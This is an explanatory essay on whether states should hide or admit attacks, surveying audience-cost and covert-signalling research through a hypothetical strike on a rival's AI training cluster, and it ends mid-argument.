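# Covert or Acknowledged Force: Deterrent Signals, Escalation Risk and Crises over AI Development

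## The choice between hidden and admitted force

A state that attacks a rival's weapons programme, factory or laboratory can hide its role or admit it publicly. The choice affects what the rival government and its citizens learn from the attack, and how easily either government can avoid escalating. Governments have faced this choice over coups, proxy wars and attacks on nuclear reactors, and some strategists now expect them to face it over artificial intelligence.

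Suppose State B is building a large training cluster, a data centre where many thousands of specialised chips work together to produce one AI model. State A's leaders fear that the model could give B a lasting military advantage, or that B could lose control of it. A has four options. It can damage the cluster without B ever noticing an attack, damage it in a way B notices but stay silent about who did it, damage it and admit responsibility, or only threaten to damage it.

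*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) named this kind of standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. The sabotage it describes ranges from covert interference with training to physical strikes on data centres, so a government that adopted the idea would have to decide at each stage whether to conceal its role.

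The unnoticed option is plausible in AI training because two runs of the same recipe can come out differently, and engineers find the results hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, an attacker could corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, and leave few signs of intrusion. B's engineers might blame bad luck. A would then have gained some delay, but B would not know that anyone objects and would probably just run the training again. A bare threat makes clear exactly what A objects to, but it breaks nothing and works only if B believes it. The other two options combine damage with a message, and they differ in how clear the message is and how many people hear it.

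### Two questions that sort the options

Two questions separate the ways of using force. Does the target know that someone attacked it? And does the attacker admit it?

| | The target knows that someone attacked it | The target does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **The attacker admits it** | Acknowledged force. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | No lasting case, because the admission tells the target |
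| **The attacker does not admit it** | Unacknowledged force. Israel's bombing of Syria's al-Kibar nuclear facility, 2007 | Clandestine operation. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran, before its discovery in 2010 |

Acknowledged, or overt, force is force that its sponsor publicly admits. A clandestine operation is one that its sponsor intends to go entirely unnoticed. Force is unacknowledged when the target knows or strongly suspects who struck it but the sponsor will not admit it. Covert action is the broadest of these terms and covers the whole bottom row of the table. It is any operation whose sponsor intends its own role to stay hidden or unadmitted, even if others work it out. The CIA organised the force that landed at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba in 1961. The invasion was impossible to hide, but the United States at first denied its part in it.

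American officials use a legal version of this vocabulary. A federal statute defines covert action as activity to influence conditions abroad where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) distinguishes covert activity, whose sponsorship is secret, from clandestine activity, which is itself secret too. Michael DeVine's companion report of the same name (2022) describes clandestine methods as tactical concealment and covert ones as strategic concealment of the sponsor.

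The label affects which legal procedure an operation must follow. A US president has to approve a covert action in a written finding and notify the congressional intelligence committees. In 2018 Congress exempted clandestine military operations in cyberspace from that procedure by classing them as traditional military activity. So if State A were the United States, a hack of B's cluster could need a presidential finding if the CIA carried it out but not if the military did, although B would see the same broken training run.

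The empty cell in the table marks a move that an attacker can make later, since a state can break its silence at any time but cannot take back an admission. Israel said nothing about al-Kibar for more than a decade and then admitted the strike. The United States ran the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan as a covert action and acknowledged it afterwards. State A could likewise sabotage the cluster unnoticed and reveal it months later, when it wanted the credit. B would then have to work out whether A had really caused the failure or was falsely claiming an accident.

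### What others know and what the attacker will admit

*Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock 2026) distinguishes attribution from deniability. Attribution means identifying who carried out an attack. It can be quick or slow, partial or complete, and a government that has identified its attacker may publish the finding or keep it secret. Deniability is the political room the attacker keeps to deny its role, however sure others are that it was responsible. People often speak of "plausible deniability" as if a denial were useful only while the culprit is in doubt.

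A state can therefore deny an operation even when observers are confident it was responsible. Few observers doubted that the "little green men", soldiers without insignia who appeared in Ukraine, came from Russia. Iran denied any part in the 2019 attacks on Saudi oil facilities despite video evidence, while the Houthis, a Yemeni movement aligned with Iran, claimed responsibility. Sukin and Hedgecock also count silence as an implicit denial, which puts Israel's long silence over al-Kibar in the same class as Iran's explicit denial. States create room for denial mainly by using a proxy, such as a militia, or by choosing a means that outsiders understand poorly, such as a cyberattack.

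A denial that informed people do not believe can still help the attacker, partly because it also reaches people who are less informed. It makes the attack less visible to the attacker's own public, gives friendly governments an excuse not to condemn it, and limits the damage to the attacker's reputation. The victim may also have reasons not to challenge the denial. Suppose B's investigators trace the damage in the cluster to A's intelligence service beyond any reasonable doubt. To prove it in public, they might have to reveal a flaw that they have not yet repaired, or show A how they caught it. If both governments keep quiet, they will know what happened but their publics will not.

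### Threats, signals and escalation

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to do something by making it fear the consequences. Compellence means pressing a rival to do something, or to stop what it is already doing. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed the term compellence in *The Art of Commitment* (1966) and distinguished it from deterrence by timing and by who has to move first. A deterrer sets up its threat and waits, ideally forever. A compeller has to start an action that stops only when the rival yields, and it needs a deadline, or the rival can delay indefinitely.

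"Do not begin that training run" is a deterrent demand, and B complies by doing nothing. "Shut down the run you have begun" is a compellent demand, and B can fairly ask how much it must shut down and for how long. Schelling made the same point by noting that "stop where you are" is clear, while "go back" doesn't specify how far. An attack on the cluster destroys equipment or spoils work, but it deters or compels B only through what B then expects A to do next.

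Resolve is a state's willingness to accept losses and risks rather than give way. Nobody can observe it directly, so governments estimate it from signals, which are acts or statements that can inform a rival about a state's resolve or aims. One act can both do damage and send a signal. In *Understanding Escalation*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Army, Michael Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues (2025) interpret the Osirak raid as an attempt by Israel both to slow Iraq's weapons work and to show that it would obstruct the programme. On their reading, Israel did not expect the raid to make Saddam Hussein want the weapons any less.

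Escalation occurs when a conflict grows in intensity or scope and crosses a threshold that at least one side considers significant. A state can therefore escalate without knowing it. A's planners might see malware in the cluster's cooling system as a modest step, while B's generals see it as an attack on the homeland. Escalation can also be gradual. Mazarr and colleagues cite the American advance towards the Yalu River in late 1950, where the danger built up over a series of moves until China entered the Korean War.

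Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist, described escalation in 1965 as a ladder with 44 rungs, from the early signs of a crisis to nuclear war. His model assumes that both sides see the same rungs in the same order and know which one they are on. Mazarr and colleagues see a problem with each assumption, and also object that the ladder makes escalation look easy to control. Planners still use ladders, partly because making one forces them to say which actions they consider worse than others.

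### Four claims about admission

State A's choice turns on four claims about what changes when an attacker admits what it did. None of them is settled.

Admitted force shows resolve better than hidden force. A government that acknowledges a strike risks retaliation and condemnation, as well as embarrassment if it later backs away, and a rival can infer resolve from its willingness to run those risks. Most researchers have thought that a rival learns very little from hidden force. In *Covert Communication* (2017), Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue against the common view that covert action is "uniquely uninformative", using Richard Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia as one of their cases. Sukin and Hedgecock are closer to the common view. They grant that deniable attacks can weaken an adversary or signal an interest, but think such attacks often do little by themselves to deter or coerce.

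Using force openly does not guarantee that the other side gets the message, though. The United States stepped up its bombing of North Vietnam in Operation Rolling Thunder mainly to convince Hanoi that the war would bring unacceptable losses. According to Mazarr and colleagues, the United States tried to look escalatory and largely failed, because operational problems muddled the signal and Hanoi was willing to bear the threatened losses anyway.

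Admitted force communicates limits better than hidden force. An attacker that admits a strike can say what it hit, why, and what would prompt another strike. If A attacks silently, B has to guess whether A objected to the size of B's cluster, a military project using it, or B's safety precautions. This uncertainty matters a good deal in AI because capability grows gradually. Schelling described how a challenger can exploit a commitment when no sharp line separates a minor transgression from a major affront. The challenger starts with an intrusion too small to provoke a reaction and enlarges it little by little. B could add chips to its cluster in the same way. A public statement might stop this by drawing a line, but only if A has a definite line in mind. Schelling also thought that compellent threats tend to convey only the general direction in which the rival should move.

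Admitted force provokes the target more, meaning that it makes the target more willing to fight. If A announces on television that it has wrecked B's most prized project, B's leaders have to answer to their own public as well as to A, and restraint starts to look humiliating. Mazarr and colleagues include political stakes, such as a government's credibility and its domestic politics, among 15 factors that affect the risk of escalation. Yet Sukin and Hedgecock, who ran survey experiments with cadets at the US Military Academy, found that deniable attacks made the cadets more inclined to escalate, though the responses they preferred were milder. Whether admitted force provokes more may therefore depend on whether the measure is how often a target retaliates or how hard.

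Hidden force leaves both sides more room to stop, as Carson argues in *Secret Wars*. According to the review at the International Security Studies Forum (ISSF), he says states intervene covertly to hide the intervention from hawkish publics, who might push for more force even at the risk of catastrophic war. Rivals that detect the intervention sometimes help by not exposing it, so it becomes an open secret that both governments know and neither acknowledges. Applied to the cluster, this would mean that B could absorb the damage without looking weak and A could stop without seeming to retreat.

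Carson himself raised an awkward consequence of this argument in an interview with E-International Relations. An intervener that trusts its rival to keep the secret runs less risk, so it may be more willing to intervene. He called this something of a moral hazard, the tendency to take more chances when someone else bears part of the danger. Quiet sabotage could make each attack on B's cluster less likely to start a war but also lead to more attacks.

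## What admitted force shows: audience costs and commitment

Any leader can claim to be ready to fight. If such claims alone made rivals back down, leaders with no intention of fighting would make them too, and rivals would have no reason to believe anybody. So a government that wants to show resolve has to do something that a government unwilling to fight would not want or dare to do. Admitting an attack may be such an act, because it exposes the government to the reactions of its own citizens as well as its rival.

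*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1994), gives the standard account of how citizens make a leader's commitments believable. It models a crisis as a "war of attrition", in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will quit first. At every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers an audience cost, the penalty for retreating from a public commitment. This penalty grows as the public confrontation goes on.

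Snyder and Borghard (2011), who reject much of the theory, stress in *The Cost of Empty Threats* that an audience cost is separate from the harm of losing the dispute. Suppose A's president does nothing about B's training cluster. A loses a military advantage, and voters may blame the president for that. If the president first vows on television to stop the cluster and then does nothing, A loses the same advantage, but the president also has to answer for the broken vow, and only that added penalty is an audience cost.

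In Fearon's model, audience costs affect a crisis in two ways. Leaders with little resolve have reason to avoid a public confrontation, so a leader who enters one and stays in it gives some evidence of being willing to fight. Audience costs can also change what a leader wants. A leader who would have backed down at the start may later find retreat worse than war, which researchers call lock-in. If one side is clearly locked in, the other backs down, but if both become locked in before either notices, they fight.

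Fearon reached the surprising conclusion that publicly visible military strength has no direct effect once a crisis has begun, because both governments took it into account when they decided to enter. From then on, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Fearon expected democracies to have stronger audiences than autocracies, and so to signal their intentions more clearly.

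### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) later distinguished this mechanism, tying hands, from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they create a penalty that they will suffer only if they fail to follow through. They sink costs when they do something expensive up front, such as mobilising troops, that does not change how fighting compares with giving way. Public threats are the usual example of tying hands, but governments have also done it by signing alliance treaties and stationing troops where an attack on an ally would kill them.

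Suppose, for example, that State A wants something from State B that is worth 1 to each of them, and that A has a 0.4 chance of winning a war over it. B does not know A's cost of fighting and considers any value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A can expect 0.4 minus that cost from a war and nothing from backing down, so it fights if the cost is under 0.4. B therefore puts the chance that A will fight at 40%.

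Now A's president publicly threatens war, and voters would punish a retreat by an amount worth 0.3. Backing down yields −0.3 instead of 0. A fights whenever 0.4 minus its cost of fighting is greater than −0.3, or whenever that cost is under 0.7. B's estimate of the chance that A will fight rises from 40% to 70%, even though A's military strength hasn't changed.

That can be enough to change B's decision. Suppose war would reduce B's payoff by 1.5, win or lose. B has a 0.6 chance of winning, so its expected payoff from war is 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9. If A is 40% likely to fight, B's expected payoff from refusing A's demand is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.9) = 0.24, which is better than the 0 it gets by conceding. If A is 70% likely to fight, B's expected payoff from refusing is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−0.9) = −0.33, so B does better to concede.

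If B refuses anyway, the same threat can push A into a bad war. When A's cost of fighting is 0.6, it expects to lose 0.2 by going to war and 0.3 by retreating, so it goes to war. If the audience cost rises to 0.6, A fights whatever its cost of fighting.

Sinking costs works differently, by making the signal too expensive for a bluffer. Suppose A would never fight but hopes to bluff B by mobilising troops. If the prize is worth 1 to A and a bluff works half the time, bluffing gains A 0.5 on average, so the signal must cost at least 0.5 to remove the incentive to bluff. A state that valued the prize at 2 would still find a signal costing 0.5 worthwhile, since the same half chance would be worth 1 to it.

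| | A fights if its cost is under | A's cost if B yields | A's cost if A backs down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No signal** | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Tied hands, with an audience cost of 0.3** | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| **Sunk cost of 0.5** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These numbers are illustrative and based on a fixed set of senders. In the tying-hands example, every possible A makes the threat, however much it would hate to fight. In a full model, some would keep quiet for fear of a challenge, so B would learn something from the fact that A made the threat. The bluffer's success rate of one half would also depend on which states B believed were mobilising.

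Fearon solved models of both kinds and found that leaders never bluff in equilibrium, meaning when each side responds as well as it can to the other. He also found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war. The table suggests why. A leader who ties hands bears no cost if the threat works, while a leader who sinks costs bears them either way. But tying hands also makes A more willing to fight, which sinking costs does not.

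### A strike that is already over

Audience cost theory is about leaders who might still fail to act, but a government that admits a finished strike has already acted. If A bombs B's computing cluster on Monday and claims responsibility on Tuesday, A has no commitment left to break, so it is hard to see how the admission alone could constrain what A does next.

An admission can still sink costs, since A bears the condemnation and the added risk of retaliation whatever it does next. These political costs are the only ones the admission adds, because a hidden strike would have used up the same munitions or secret access to B's network. Whether B's leaders can learn something from those losses when the strike stays secret is a separate question.

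According to Fearon, a costly act informs a rival about a state's resolve only if it is harder on states with low resolve than on states with high resolve. If A's government expects approval at home for wrecking B's prized project, it loses little by admitting the strike. B should then conclude that the strike was popular in A, but not that A would accept a long war.

The case changes if A's president adds a promise, for instance to destroy any replacement cluster above a certain size. If B rebuilds, A has to strike again or break its word, so the promise ties A's hands in the sense of the example above. A justification without a promise is harder to classify. "We destroyed this cluster because B's military was using it" implies that A would destroy another military cluster too, but theory alone can't settle whether voters would hold a president to an implication. There is some experimental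 evidence on a similar question.

### Military moves that do both

Sinking costs and tying hands are also harder to separate in practice than in theory. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that a state pays for a mobilisation whatever happens next, and that the mobilisation also makes it more likely to win if war comes. Being more likely to win gives the state more reason to fight, so mobilising ties its hands by purely military means. He finds it difficult to think of a military act that only sinks costs, and suggests exercises far from any potential war zone as a possible example.

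In his model, one state holds a territory and chooses how much to spend defending it. A second state, which alone knows how much it values the territory, sees this spending and either accepts the situation or mobilises too. If it mobilises, the holder can give up, attack first or wait. If the holder waits, the challenger either retreats or goes to war. The chance that an attacker wins is λm / (λm + n), where m is what the attacker has mobilised, n is what its opponent has mobilised, and λ is above 1 if striking first is an advantage and below 1 if it is better to wait.

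If λ is 1, the formula fits the earlier example. Suppose A has mobilised 0.2 and B 0.3. A's chance of winning is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and A fights if its cost is under 0.4. If A raises its mobilisation to 0.45, its chance becomes 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6, and it now fights at any cost under 0.6, without any voters being involved. But B can respond by raising its own mobilisation to 0.675, which brings A's chance back down to 0.4 after both sides have spent more.

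Slantchev draws several conclusions that differ from Fearon's. Bluffing is possible in equilibrium. A peaceful outcome may involve more military spending than a war. If each side mobilises enough to commit itself but too little to undo the other's commitment, both can prefer war to backing down. A state can also commit itself without involving its voters, which somewhat weakens the argument that democracies are better at signalling.

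After an admitted strike, B should therefore look at what A's forces are doing as well as what its president says. To bomb a distant data centre, A may have to move aircraft, tankers and air defences within range. If they stay there after the raid, A is better placed to strike again and has more reason to do so, even if the president promised nothing. A cyberattack may instead make A's next attack harder, because B's engineers will close the flaw that A exploited once they find it. So A could make the same public admission after an operation that left it readier to fight or after one that used up its best weapon.

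There is a little evidence on whether sunk costs or tied hands make a signal effective. Post (2014), in *Strength in Signals*, a master's thesis at the University of Virginia, compared demonstrations of force with different levels of each. Targets complied more often when a demonstration tied the sender's hands to some degree, and larger sunk costs made no difference. This fits the view that an admission without a commitment adds little. But governments choose when to tie their hands, and they may do so mostly in crises they already expect to win, so a comparison of real crises can't fully separate the effect of the signal from the circumstances in which leaders send it.

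### Experiments on backing down

Audience costs are hard to measure from historical cases. If leaders fear a backlash, they will avoid backing down when it would be worst, and researchers will see only the mild ones. Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, describes how he avoided this problem by asking survey respondents about hypothetical crises. For the best-known of these experiments, published in 2007, he surveyed a representative sample of 1,127 American adults in 2004.

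All the respondents in Tomz's experiment read that one country had sent its military to take over a neighbour. Tomz randomly varied the details, including the attacker's strength, motives and form of government, and whether the invasion would affect American safety and the American economy. Half the respondents then read that the president stayed out, and the other half read that the president threatened to use force but did not follow through. The invader won in both versions. Of those who read about the empty threat, 49% disapproved of the president's handling of the crisis, against 33% of those who read that the president stayed out. The difference of 16 percentage points, with a margin of about 6 either way, is a direct measure of the audience cost.

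In other experiments, Tomz found that the audience cost increases with the level of military escalation. That matters for admitted force because a government that has dropped bombs has escalated much further than one that has only spoken.

Audience costs can also influence leaders only if leaders expect them. In 2006 Tomz and three students interviewed 75 members of the British House of Commons, 47 of whom took part in a version of the experiment. Of those told that a prime minister had made an empty threat, 59% expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15% of those told that the prime minister had stayed out. Because so few took part, the true gap could plausibly be from 19 to 66 points. The politicians who agreed to be interviewed were also more interested in foreign affairs than their colleagues, although that may make them better informants about how British governments think.

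The 16 points may combine two penalties, however, because voters might dislike both a president's threat and the retreat that follows it. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, distinguish the penalty for saying one thing and doing another from the penalty for threatening force in the first place, which they call a belligerence cost. The standard experiment can't separate the two because it compares an empty threat with no threat at all. Their own experiment separated them, and they concluded that earlier studies may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency.

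The distinction matters for the theory because only the inconsistency penalty gives a president a reason to follow through. He incurs the belligerence penalty as soon as he makes the threat, whether or not he carries it out, so it is a sunk cost. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of the 16 points came from people who disliked the threat itself. Only the other 6 would then give him a reason to carry it out. In further surveys the same researchers found that hawks worry about the harm to the country's reputation from inconsistency, while doves worry just as much about the harm from belligerence. A president with a dovish base therefore has a harder time making a threat binding, and will also lose more support by admitting a strike.

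Critics of the experiments think that even the inconsistency penalty may have little to do with foreign policy. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, argues that people dislike inconsistent politicians in any domain. To check whether the disapproval was specific to foreign crises, the critics ran a placebo test that gave some Americans the usual story about a president in such a crisis and others a comparison story. The source of the disapproval may not matter much to a leader deciding whether to keep a promise, but it matters more for the claim that voters are protecting their country's credibility abroad.

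Party loyalty seems to protect leaders from audience costs less than one might expect. In *An Experiment on Political Polarization and Audience Costs*, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf surveyed Americans during the 2016 presidential transition and found that Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Donald Trump. A president's choice of words also matters. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager reports survey evidence that strong rhetoric can make audience costs so large, compared with the approval lost by fighting, that presidents would sometimes prefer to fight a war they will not win. This is the bad war of the earlier example, in which A fights at a loss because retreat would be worse.

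Scott Sagan argued in 2000 that even vague nuclear threats create a "commitment trap". In 1991, for example, George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein that Iraq would pay a terrible price if it used chemical weapons, without saying what the price was. Sagan reasoned that if Iraq had used them, a president who had made such a threat would have felt compelled to retaliate with nuclear weapons to protect his reputation.

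A survey experiment with 1,001 American adults tested whether the public would hold a president to his threats. Participants read social media posts by a fictional President Smith about an imminent North Korean chemical attack. In one version he only announced the intelligence. In another he added that all military options were on the table, and in a third he threatened to use the American nuclear arsenal. In the scenario, North Korea then attacked Okinawa and killed 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American soldiers. Smith responded with either nuclear or conventional weapons.

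When Smith held back from nuclear weapons after a vague threat, his approval was statistically indistinguishable from what it was when he had made no threat. Holding back after an explicit nuclear threat lowered his approval. After a vague threat, participants disapproved more of a nuclear strike than of a conventional one, so public opinion discouraged the nuclear response to which the threat had supposedly committed him. A follow-up survey of 151 people suggested that participants had not missed the hint, since respondents considered a nuclear response about as likely after the vague threat as after the explicit one.

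The design leaves some room for doubt because the sample came from an online platform with quotas for gender and party, and Smith always retaliated in some way. Allies and enemies may also judge a vague threat more harshly than voters do. Still, this is the best available evidence on the classification problem left open above. If citizens don't hold a president to "all options are on the table", they probably won't hold him to the implication that a second cluster would be attacked like the first. An admission meant to bind the president who makes it therefore has to contain an explicit promise.

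Erik Lin-Greenberg found in survey experiments that even after an explicit threat, leaders can reduce audience costs by taking a milder action than the one they threatened, such as air strikes or sanctions instead of an invasion. A president who had vowed to bomb any new cluster could perhaps order a cyberattack on it instead. But the milder action only reduces audience costs if voters hear about it, so a covert cyberattack wouldn't help.

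None of these scenarios includes a leader who strikes once, admits it, and then lets the rival rebuild, which is the situation A would be in. Any prediction of how voters would react is a guess based on how they judge leaders who only talk.

### Audience costs in real crises

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, among them Suez, the Cuban missile crisis, the Sino-Indian War and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Their first explanation is that leaders rarely make the kind of threat the theory requires. They cite Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's earlier study of twentieth-century crises, which found no case in which a threat committed a government to something it was not already prepared to do. Leaders prefer to warn of "grave consequences" and leave the time, place and trigger open. When they have to retreat, they can argue that the rival's act wasn't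 the kind they had warned against, or that they have already responded by milder means, such as boycotting the rival's Olympics.

Fearon conceded in 1997 that leaders often make vague threats and later back down, which should not happen in his model. He suggested that leaders may hedge for reasons his model leaves out, such as not wanting to put the rival's reputation at stake, upset dovish voters or give hawkish allies unconditional support.

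Snyder and Borghard also argue that citizens care far more about the substance of a policy than about whether a leader does what he said he would. They found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Where audience costs did appear, the public was already hawkish and had often pressed for the threat, so it's hard to tell whether people were punishing a broken promise or a weak policy. Citizens also care about national honour whether or not their leader has promised anything.

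If this holds for State A, an admission would matter less than it seems. Voters alarmed by B's cluster would punish a president who let B rebuild it, whether or not the president had vowed to prevent that, and voters who weren't alarmed would forgive a broken vow. B would therefore learn more about A's resolve from A's opinion polls than from its public statements.

Defenders of the theory reasonably answer that it predicts scarce evidence, because leaders who fear audience costs take care not to incur them. Snyder and Borghard accept that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but they think the main reason is that empty threats are bad policy. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in the archives because a cautious leader would behave the same way under both. The historical work does show fairly convincingly that leaders seldom choose to tie their hands tightly. The experiments give respondents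 an unmistakable threat and no excuse for backing down, while real presidents have more control over how clear their threats are and what excuses they can offer.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg (2012) reached a similar conclusion after studying about a dozen great-power crises that involved at least one democratic great power and ended without war (criteria quoted in the course notes *Audience costs*). He reasoned that audience costs matter only if the adversary understands that the democracy's leaders would find it hard to back down, and he found no evidence that this happened. He argued that democratic leaders often avoid committing themselves, that opponents ignore the commitments those leaders do make, and that other factors explain the outcomes better.

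Slantchev replied that part of this criticism does not apply, since the theory does not cover how a country's form of government affects its ability to generate audience costs. This defence sets aside Fearon's hypothesis that democracies signal better, which he added to his model and which is a large part of what made the theory famous. Trachtenberg's choice of cases is a more serious weakness. In the model, two governments that have both tied their hands go to war, so a study of crises that ended peacefully can't contain any examples of that.

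The statistical evidence that democracies make more effective threats has also weakened. Researchers reported support for this idea in 2001, but they relied on general datasets of international disputes. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser argued in 2012 that those datasets were unsuitable because many of the disputes involved no real threat. They built a new dataset of military threats and their outcomes and, according to the encyclopedia entry *Audience cost*, found no relationship between a country's form of government and the success of its threats. This is strong evidence against a democratic advantage, but it doesn't prove that audience costs don't exist, because the result would look the same if autocrats faced them too.

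### Audiences in autocracies

The second possibility has a good deal of support. In research that Tomz calls path-breaking, Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that an autocrat can face audience costs without holding elections, as long as members of the elite have a reason to punish a leader who backs down and are able to act together. The risk of punishment makes the leader's threats more credible only if foreign governments can see it. A party politburo or a group of senior officers may meet these conditions, but the elite under a dictator who has made everyone afraid of everyone else may not. Statistical analysis of military disputes supports the argument, since democracies were no better at generating audience costs than most autocracies.

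Tomz also asked his British politicians who would be more likely to lose power after backing down in a military confrontation. Of those who answered, 46% chose the leader of a democracy, 32% chose the leader of a dictatorship, and 22% saw no difference. The sample is too small to rule out chance as the explanation for the gap. Some of the politicians thought dictators were vulnerable because they can't share the blame for a failure and depend on looking strong. They also said dictators have more to fear from losing office, since a deposed dictator may well be killed while a defeated prime minister can retire.

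Asking about particular institutions may therefore be more useful than asking about democracy in general. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* uses data on real disputes to estimate audience costs, and finds that press freedom, rules for appointing and removing the leader, and historical rivalries all affect their size. It estimates that leaders with higher audience costs start more disputes, but that other countries are less willing to start disputes with them, and that on balance higher costs would mean more peace. This is some reassurance about the risk of lock-in, although an average over many ordinary disputes is weak evidence about one exceptional crisis.

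State B has to judge A's audience from outside. If A has a free press and regular elections, B can read what A's citizens expect of their president after an admitted strike. If A's leader answers only to colleagues who meet in private, he could admit the strike and promise another, and B might still not know what he would lose by breaking his word.

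## What hidden force can tell a rival's leaders

A government that hides its part in an attack gives its citizens nothing to hold it to, so audience costs can't make its threats believable. The rival's leaders may still know who attacked them, because their intelligence services see much more than the public does. Carson and Yarhi-Milo build their theory on this gap. They describe covert action as taking place on a "backstage", hidden from most people but visible to the attacker's local allies and strategic adversaries, the two audiences it most wants to impress.

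### Why a rival can read a covert act

Carson and Yarhi-Milo call a signal intelligible if the other side can grasp its basic message, and credible if the other side has reason to believe it. They argue that covert acts are intelligible because governments share a "basic communicative grammar" about such operations. Suppose State A has been giving rifles to rebels fighting State B's ally, and then starts giving them anti-aircraft missiles. B's officers will understand that A has raised its stake in the war, because B would mean much the same by a similar step.

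Rivals presumably learn to interpret each other's covert actions through practice. By the 1970s Washington and Moscow had each spent decades supporting the other's enemies. There is no comparable public record of governments sabotaging one another's AI training runs. B's leaders might recognise an attack on their cluster as hostile but have little idea how serious a step A considered it.

### What Angola and Afghanistan show

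Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue that covert acts are credible because they involve costs and risks that an indifferent government would avoid, namely sunk costs, the risk of counter-escalation and domestic political risk. They tested the idea on two Cold War conflicts, using recently declassified documents to trace what each superpower intended and what others inferred. In Angola, the Soviet Union and Cuba backed one side in the civil war that began in 1975, while the CIA secretly armed two rival movements. In Afghanistan, the CIA armed the resistance to the Soviet occupation through Pakistan. Carson and Yarhi-Milo found that adversaries and local partners noticed the weapons supplies and drew conclusions about the supplier's resolve.

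Sunk costs are the simplest of the three. A state that ships weapons to a distant war can't get them back. In Angola, observers could compare what the two sides spent. President Gerald Ford's programme began with $6 million, and Time magazine reported during the war that the Russians seemed to have started earlier and with more. Anyone who judged resolve by spending would have concluded that Moscow cared more. In Afghanistan, American spending grew during the 1980s and eventually paid for Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, so Moscow could see the commitment increase.

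The risk of counter-escalation is the danger that the rival will answer with something worse. This happened in Angola when Cuba sent thousands of combat troops. The CIA's *Angola*, an assessment the agency later declassified, judged that these troops and the large Soviet aid effort mattered most to the outcome, and that more outside aid would not have enabled the American-backed movements to win. Ford had therefore run a real risk without persuading Moscow to hold back. During the war in Afghanistan, Pakistan bore much of this danger because it let weapons cross its territory while Soviet forces were fighting next door.

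A leader takes a domestic risk when he acts covertly despite strong opposition at home. Exposure would hurt him, so his willingness to go ahead shows that he is more hawkish than his political rivals. Ford approved the Angolan programme although officials in the State Department and the CIA opposed it. The risk became real when Congress found out and the Senate voted, on 20 December 1975, to end covert aid to the anti-communist forces. The *Clark Amendment article* from Brooklyn College recounts that a second amendment later extended the ban. The resulting law prohibited even covert paramilitary involvement in Angola (Federation of American Scientists, 2016).

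The Senate vote shows a weakness in this mechanism. Opposition at home makes a covert act more impressive while it stays secret, but also makes it hard to continue. Moscow could conclude that Ford wanted to keep fighting but Congress would not let him. Local partners could see this too. According to the CIA, South Africa began withdrawing its troops in January 1976 partly because of the controversy in Congress. Moscow probably learned less through this mechanism in the case of Afghanistan, where Congress largely supported the aid.

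A rival's leaders may also draw the wrong inference from covert force. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger called Soviet activity in Angola a threat to détente because it was so far outside Moscow's usual range of interests. Time reported that the Russians professed surprise that the United States should care about a country so far from its own borders. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2025) attributes the growth of superpower involvement to unintended signals and misunderstanding, since neither government thought Angola particularly important. If that is correct, each side overestimated the other's resolve. This is compatible with Carson and Yarhi-Milo, who show that governments infer resolve from covert aid, because those governments may have inferred too much.

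### Resolve or weakness

Covert action involves costs and risks, but open action usually involves more of both. In *Article Review 76*, O'Rourke (2017) called the theory persuasive overall but asked why a rival wouldn't take a covert intervention as a sign of weakness.

She made this point about each mechanism. Covert interventions cost less than open ones, and the government doesn't have to account publicly for the money, so a leader who worried about being bound by sunk costs would prefer them. States often intervene covertly to reduce the chance of escalation, as Carson himself had argued about the Korean War. A leader may also hide an operation because he expects the public to dislike it, and he might then well back down if someone exposed it. Richard Helms, a former director of the CIA, said covert actions were designed so that they "did not explode in the President's face".

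O'Rourke's own research suggests how often an open alternative was available. She counted 66 covert and 6 overt American attempts at regime change during the Cold War. When the target was the Soviet Union or one of its Eastern European allies, Washington ruled out open intervention because it feared a third world war, and O'Rourke accepts that observers would discount that option too. In most of the other cases, American leaders could have invaded but thought the stakes too low. In Guatemala in 1954 and Chile between 1964 and 1973, policymakers knew an invasion was more likely to succeed but chose covert action because it was cheaper and did less harm to America's reputation.

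Carson and Yarhi-Milo anticipated part of this objection. They argue that when domestic or other constraints keep a leader from acting openly, observers compare the covert act with diplomacy or inaction instead of open action, so it looks resolute.

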